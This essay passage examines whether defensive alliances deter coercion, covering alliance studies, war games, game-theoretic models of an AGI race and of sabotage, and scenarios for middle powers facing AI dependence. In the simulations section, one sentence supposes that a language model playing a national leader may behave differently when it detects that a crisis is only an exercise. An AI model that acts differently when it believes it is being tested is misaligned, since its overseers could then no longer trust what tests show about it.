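Jesse Johnson and Leeds later examined defence agreements worldwide from 1816 to 2001. Other states were less likely to attack a country once it had entered a defence pact, according to *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011). The country was also no more likely to attack others, so the fear that a protected ally will start conflicts is usually unfounded.

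Another study, by Johnson, Leeds and Wu, found that potential attackers were 25% less likely to start a dispute when the target had militarily strong allies, 31% less likely when the target and its allies had similar foreign policies, and 23% less likely when they coordinated their forces closely in peacetime, according to Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015). These reductions are modest. If one country has a 1% chance each year of starting a dispute with another, the chance of at least one dispute in 20 years is about 18%. Cutting the yearly chance by a quarter lowers that to about 14%.

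A government that relies on a protector should worry about the foreign policy figure if the two are quarrelling over trade or technology rules, since outsiders may notice the quarrel too. The coordination figure is more encouraging, because allies can build joint defences without agreeing about everything.

All these results concern armed force. The records leave out suppliers' refusals to sell, most cyberattacks, and private threats that worked. The results are therefore reasonable evidence about military coercion by a stronger state, but weak evidence about other channels of coercion.

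### Why the effect of a pact is hard to isolate

Countries often sign defence pacts because they feel threatened, and this can make a useful pact look harmful. Suppose countries in dangerous regions have a 20% chance of a dispute each year, countries in safe regions have a 5% chance, and a pact cuts a country's risk by 30%. If only the countries in dangerous regions sign, those with pacts face a 14% chance and those without face a 5% chance. A simple comparison would suggest that pacts nearly triple the risk.

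Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, divided the record into ten-year windows, noted whether a country formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared the number of conflicts before and after that date. Before 1945, disputes and wars became more frequent after new alliances. Between 1945 and 2000, disputes became less frequent after new alliances, but wars did not, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?*. The pre-1945 results fit a theory called "steps to war", in which a rival sees the new pact as a threat and responds in kind.

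A before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because countries may sign just as the danger is growing. Suppose a neighbour's rearmament is about to raise a country's yearly risk of a dispute from 10% to 20%, and a new pact holds it to 14%. Disputes become more common after the country signs, even though the pact prevented a larger increase. Kenwick and colleagues tried to correct for this but acknowledge that they did not fully succeed, so they do not claim that alliances cause the conflicts that follow them.

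Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their finding holds under many of the changes in method. They think the one change that alters it is appropriate for testing the steps-to-war theory but not for testing deterrence. They add that both theories could be partly right.

In *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, James Morrow used a formal model to show that both camps had included cases that could not settle whether alliances deter or provoke. He then reanalysed their data and found suggestive evidence that alliances provoke only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they have one. If he is right, adding AI defences to NATO is less likely to provoke Russia than a new pact is to provoke a power its members have had few dealings with.

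The speed and size of the shift in power probably matter as well. A rival that expects a new alliance to leave it much weaker has a reason to fight before the alliance takes effect. In 1990, West German loans and other concessions helped persuade the Soviet Union to accept a united Germany in NATO. An alliance that gave several new members a superpower's best military AI within months might shift power too quickly for anyone to negotiate similar concessions.

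Whether defensive alliances deter attacks is still debated. In *Alliances and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, the political scientist Miles Williams ran a simple test on data from 1816 to 2014 and found that defensive alliances had no significant effect on who started confrontations. He suspects that his measure was too crude, because it counted every defence pact a country had. Johnson and Leeds had left out secret pacts, pacts that obliged the ally to help only against some other enemy, and one-sided pacts in which the target gave help but received none. A potential attacker has no reason to fear any of these. Likewise, a private understanding between allies about AI attacks would not deter an attacker until the allies made it known.

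### How often allies kept their promises

Other researchers have studied whether allies chose to fight after deterrence failed. Their estimates vary widely, as Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023) recounts. Two studies from the 1980s found that allies honoured about a quarter of their commitments. In 2000, Leeds and colleagues put the figure at nearly three-quarters. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to 2003 and lowered the figure to half. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* gives a newer estimate of about two-thirds.

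| Researchers | Years covered | Commitments honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two studies from the 1980s | To 1965 | 27% and 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues, 2000 | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all pacts | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* | About 200 years | About two-thirds |

Much of the difference comes from how each study defined a promise. In the early studies, an ally that stayed out of a war counted as breaking its promise, even if it had promised only to consult or stay neutral. Leeds and colleagues read the treaties and counted only the wars that each one covered. For instance, the United States limited its duties in the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to communist aggression, so the treaty did not oblige it to defend Pakistan against India in 1971. The United States did, however,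 have a separate agreement with Pakistan.

The lower estimates also reflect a worse record since 1945. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* traces the decline among alliances with many members to a few closely related cases, which are weak evidence of what NATO would do.

By Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's method, the United States has not honoured a single commitment since 1945. Storm thinks this result is due more to the method than to American conduct. The method considers only wars between states, and it counts a promise as kept only if the ally joins the fighting. In 1958 China shelled Kinmen, an island near its coast held by Taiwan's government. The United States reinforced its fleet and escorted supply ships towards the island, and China did not invade. The method does not count this help because American forces did not join the fighting, although it may have been what Taiwan needed.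 Nor would it count sending engineers to restore an ally's power grid.

A more basic problem with wartime records is that attackers choose whom to attack. They tend to avoid countries whose allies look certain to fight, so wars rarely test the most reliable promises. The following invented example has 100 defence pacts, 80 firm and 20 shaky.

| | Firm pacts | Shaky pacts | All pacts |
|---|---|---|---|
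| Number | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Chance that allies would fight | 90% | 20% | 76% on average |
| Pacts that an attacker challenges | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Promises that allies keep | 3.6 | 2 | 5.6, or 40% |

The average pact has a 76% chance of being honoured, but a researcher who looked only at the 14 wars would conclude that allies keep 40% of their promises. That 40% is close to the 41% that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found for defence pacts, but many other combinations of numbers would produce the same figure. An unchallenged pact does not prove that the allies would have fought, since perhaps nobody wanted to attack.

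New kinds of attack may test promises of mutual defense more often. Attackers have had more than 75 years to judge whether NATO would respond to an invasion. They have much less evidence about how it would respond to an AI agent that shuts down ports, so they are more likely to try such an attack.

Governments also choose what to promise, and one that promises little can keep its word every time without deterring anybody. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, studied alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003 and found that democracies allied with one another were more likely to promise future consultation instead of committing in advance to act. They attribute this to democratic leaders' fear of serious consequences if they break a promise. Pax Silica, the American AI grouping, is worded so vaguely that it would be very easy to honour.

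Alliance violations also follow a pattern. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states were more likely to violate treaties after their power or how they made policy had changed. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to do so, which she attributes to the milder consequences they face. Nieman and Gibler give more weight to the allies' regional environment than to democracy or shared values, and found that allies break their commitments more often in dangerous regions.

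Most of these warning signs would apply to a state pulling ahead in AI. It would be a major power, its power would be growing quickly, and the countries relying on it would need help most when their surroundings were dangerous. Leeds's finding also gives some historical support to Patell and Guest's worry that a leading state's promise may not survive a shift in its power or a change of government.

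### Exercises and simulated governments

In an exercise, people play the role of a government in a crisis, and researchers record what they decide. Exercises can include AI systems that do not yet exist, which historical records cannot. But the players know that no real city will lose electricity if they refuse a demand, so they may be braver or more reckless than real leaders.

The results of war games have sometimes matched how coercion later turned out. In September 1964, senior American officials and officers played Sigma II-64, a game that explored whether bombing would make North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South. In the game, North Vietnam did not give in. The United States began sustained bombing the following March, and North Vietnam had still not given in after more than three years of it. One accurate result does not prove that the method works, since people tend to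 remember the games that matched later events and forget the others.

A single game can show that an outcome is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. If ten runs of a crisis all end without war, the true chance of war could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 300 peaceful runs, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Officials do not have time to play 300 games, but language models can play national leaders at little cost.

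Running a simulation more times makes its estimate more precise but no more accurate. Three hundred runs of one model don't represent 300 different leaders, and they may all reflect the same ideas about deterrence from the same books. The model may also behave differently if it detects that the crisis is an exercise. Researchers could check for these problems by giving people and models the same crisis and comparing their choices. Simulations are more directly useful when the model plays an AI adviser, because officials may well consult one in a real crisis, and its advice to escalate would matter even if no human leader would have thought of it.

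Exercises could help settle a dispute in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security.

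These essays report no experiments, but their arguments could be tested in a game. Organisers could give half the teams accurate reports on their rival's progress and the other half only rumours. Within each half, some teams would have two years before the rival was due to finish and others two months. If Kreps is right, accurate reports should stop most preventive attacks even when time is short. If Brundage is right, the two-month games should go badly with or without accurate reports.

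### What models of an AI race assume

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a game-theoretic model, with numerical payoffs instead of human players, to set out the case for racing to AGI before they argue against it. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back, and the table gives the value of each outcome to one of the states.

| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
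| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the two authors stress that only the order of the payoffs matters.

That order assumes that (1) AGI is feasible soon, (2) whoever controls it alone would gain a decisive advantage, (3) each state's security depends on who gains that advantage, and (4) some other state is already racing or likely to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the second and fourth assumptions. They also argue that even if all four were true, racing would greatly increase the dangers of misuse, preventive war and losing control of AI.

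Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing by 1.5, so that racing alone is worth 2.5 and racing together is worth 0.5. Holding back is now better if the rival also holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races. If a state thinks its rival will race with probability p, holding back is worth 3(1 − p) and racing is worth 2.5(1 − p) + 0.5p, so holding back is the better choice when p is below 50%.

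That result assumes that a state which holds back escapes the dangers of its rival's race, but a war or an uncontrolled AI would probably harm it too. If it also loses 1.5 when its rival races alone, it should hold back only if p is below 20%. Shared danger gives both states a stronger reason to agree on restraint but makes holding back alone less attractive.

A threat of sabotage changes the original game in a similar way. Suppose a state that holds back can disable a lone racer's project with probability s, and that each side then ends up with 2. Racing alone is worth 4 − 2s and holding back alone is worth 2s. A state should then hold back if

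p < 2s − 1

In the first MAIM example, the rival had a 42% chance of stopping the project. This makes the right-hand side negative, so both states race. If that chance, s, is 70%, each state holds back as long as it thinks the rival is less than 40% likely to race. With the inspections in the last row of that example, s is about 90% and the limit rises to 80%. In this model, holding back therefore depends on both sabotage and trust, because a state that expects its rival to race will race too.

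The model leaves out mistakes and war. If a state that holds back still has a 20% chance of being sabotaged, because its rival misreads an innocent project, and each side then gets a payoff of 2, the limit on p falls from 40% to 25% when s is 70%. War is a bigger problem. If sabotage might start a war that would leave each side with −10, a state that sees its rival racing gains from sabotage only while the chance of war is below about 12%. Above that, it would do better to accept defeat, so its threat of sabotage is not credible.

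Anyone who doubts such a model's conclusion can point to the number they dispute, such as the certain loss of the deposit in Patell and Guest's model. But the numbers have to come from outside the model, and nobody has measured the chance that sabotage between nuclear powers leads to war.

### Four futures for middle powers

Researchers can also use scenarios to test whether a strategy would still make sense if the future turned out differently. In their October 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy and his colleagues sort possible futures by the speed of AI progress and by the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. They call the four resulting worlds Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access, and Adopt for Advantage.

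In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and American models pull far ahead of Chinese ones, because AI companies learn to stop distillation and keep their methods secret, and the United States protects its lead in chips by enforcing its export controls. Washington then has both the means and the motive to keep the best models for itself. The open models of 2026 are too close behind closed ones to fit this scenario, but the same lag would matter far more if progress sped up.

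Winter-Levy and his colleagues judge that the most robust strategy is to control something essential to the AI supply chain. They think this would help in almost every future, especially those where AI threatens middle powers most. A simple example with invented values shows why a strategy can be a good choice without being the best one in every future.

| Speed of progress | Gap to cheap models | Value of supply-chain leverage | Value of using foreign AI widely |
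|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | 8 | 1 |
| Fast | Small | 5 | 7 |
| Slow | Large | 6 | 4 |
| Slow | Small | 4 | 8 |

Using foreign AI widely is the better strategy in two of the four worlds, but it leaves the country badly exposed in the first. If all four worlds are equally likely, leverage is worth 5.75 on average and wide use is worth 5. If the other three worlds remained equally likely, a government would prefer wide use only if it thought slow progress with a small gap had at least a 37% chance.

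Winter-Levy and his colleagues say their two variables are linked, since heavy reliance on computing power could produce both fast progress and a large gap. The world could also move from one future to another. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and guard against the most dangerous outcomes. But they also warn against waiting too long, citing Taiwan's investment in chips in the 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s as large bets that paid off.

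Those examples were chosen for how they turned out, so they have the same weakness as a list of wars that deterrence failed to prevent. Other governments have subsidised chipmakers that never became industry leaders. The scenarios also cannot show whether a country that relies on American protection, as Taiwan does, would dare to use its leverage.

### What a better test would contain

A more useful exercise would begin with a demand. One team might play a superpower that wants a smaller country to stop selling chipmaking equipment to the superpower's rival. AI agents shut down the smaller country's main port. The superpower publicly blames a runaway agent but privately offers to help restore the port once the sales stop. The smaller country must decide whether to give in, and its ally whether to help.

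The ally should have interests of its own, such as banks that run on the superpower's models. The evidence about who attacked the port should be incomplete. In some games, one player should secretly learn that the rival stole the superpower's model months ago, so the obvious suspect may be innocent.

The organisers could then vary whether the smaller country and its ally have a pact, how good the evidence is, whether the ally depends on the superpower's models, and whether a theft has taken place. With two settings for each of these four factors, there would be 16 versions of the game. To detect a fall from 60% to 40% in how often the smaller country gives in, they would need about 95 games at each setting. Each game would count towards all four comparisons, so 192 games, 12 of each version, would be enough.

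Students and language models could play most of these games. Serving officials could play a few of the same versions so the organisers could check whether they chose differently. Before each decision, players would write down how likely they thought the demand was to succeed, how likely the ally was to respond, and what they expected to suffer if they held back. If the superpower attacked despite a pact, these notes would show whether its player had doubted the ally or had expected it to help and attacked anyway.

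Governments could run some tests without any players. A health ministry could disconnect a few hospitals from their foreign AI models for a day, with staff standing by to reconnect them, and see which work stopped. That would provide a real figure for the monthly loss from a cut-off, which determined whether the European Union could hold out in the earlier example. A cyber agency could send an ally an unannounced report of a harmless flaw on a Friday night and time the reply, to see whether the report would sit unread as OpenAI's warning to Services Australia did.
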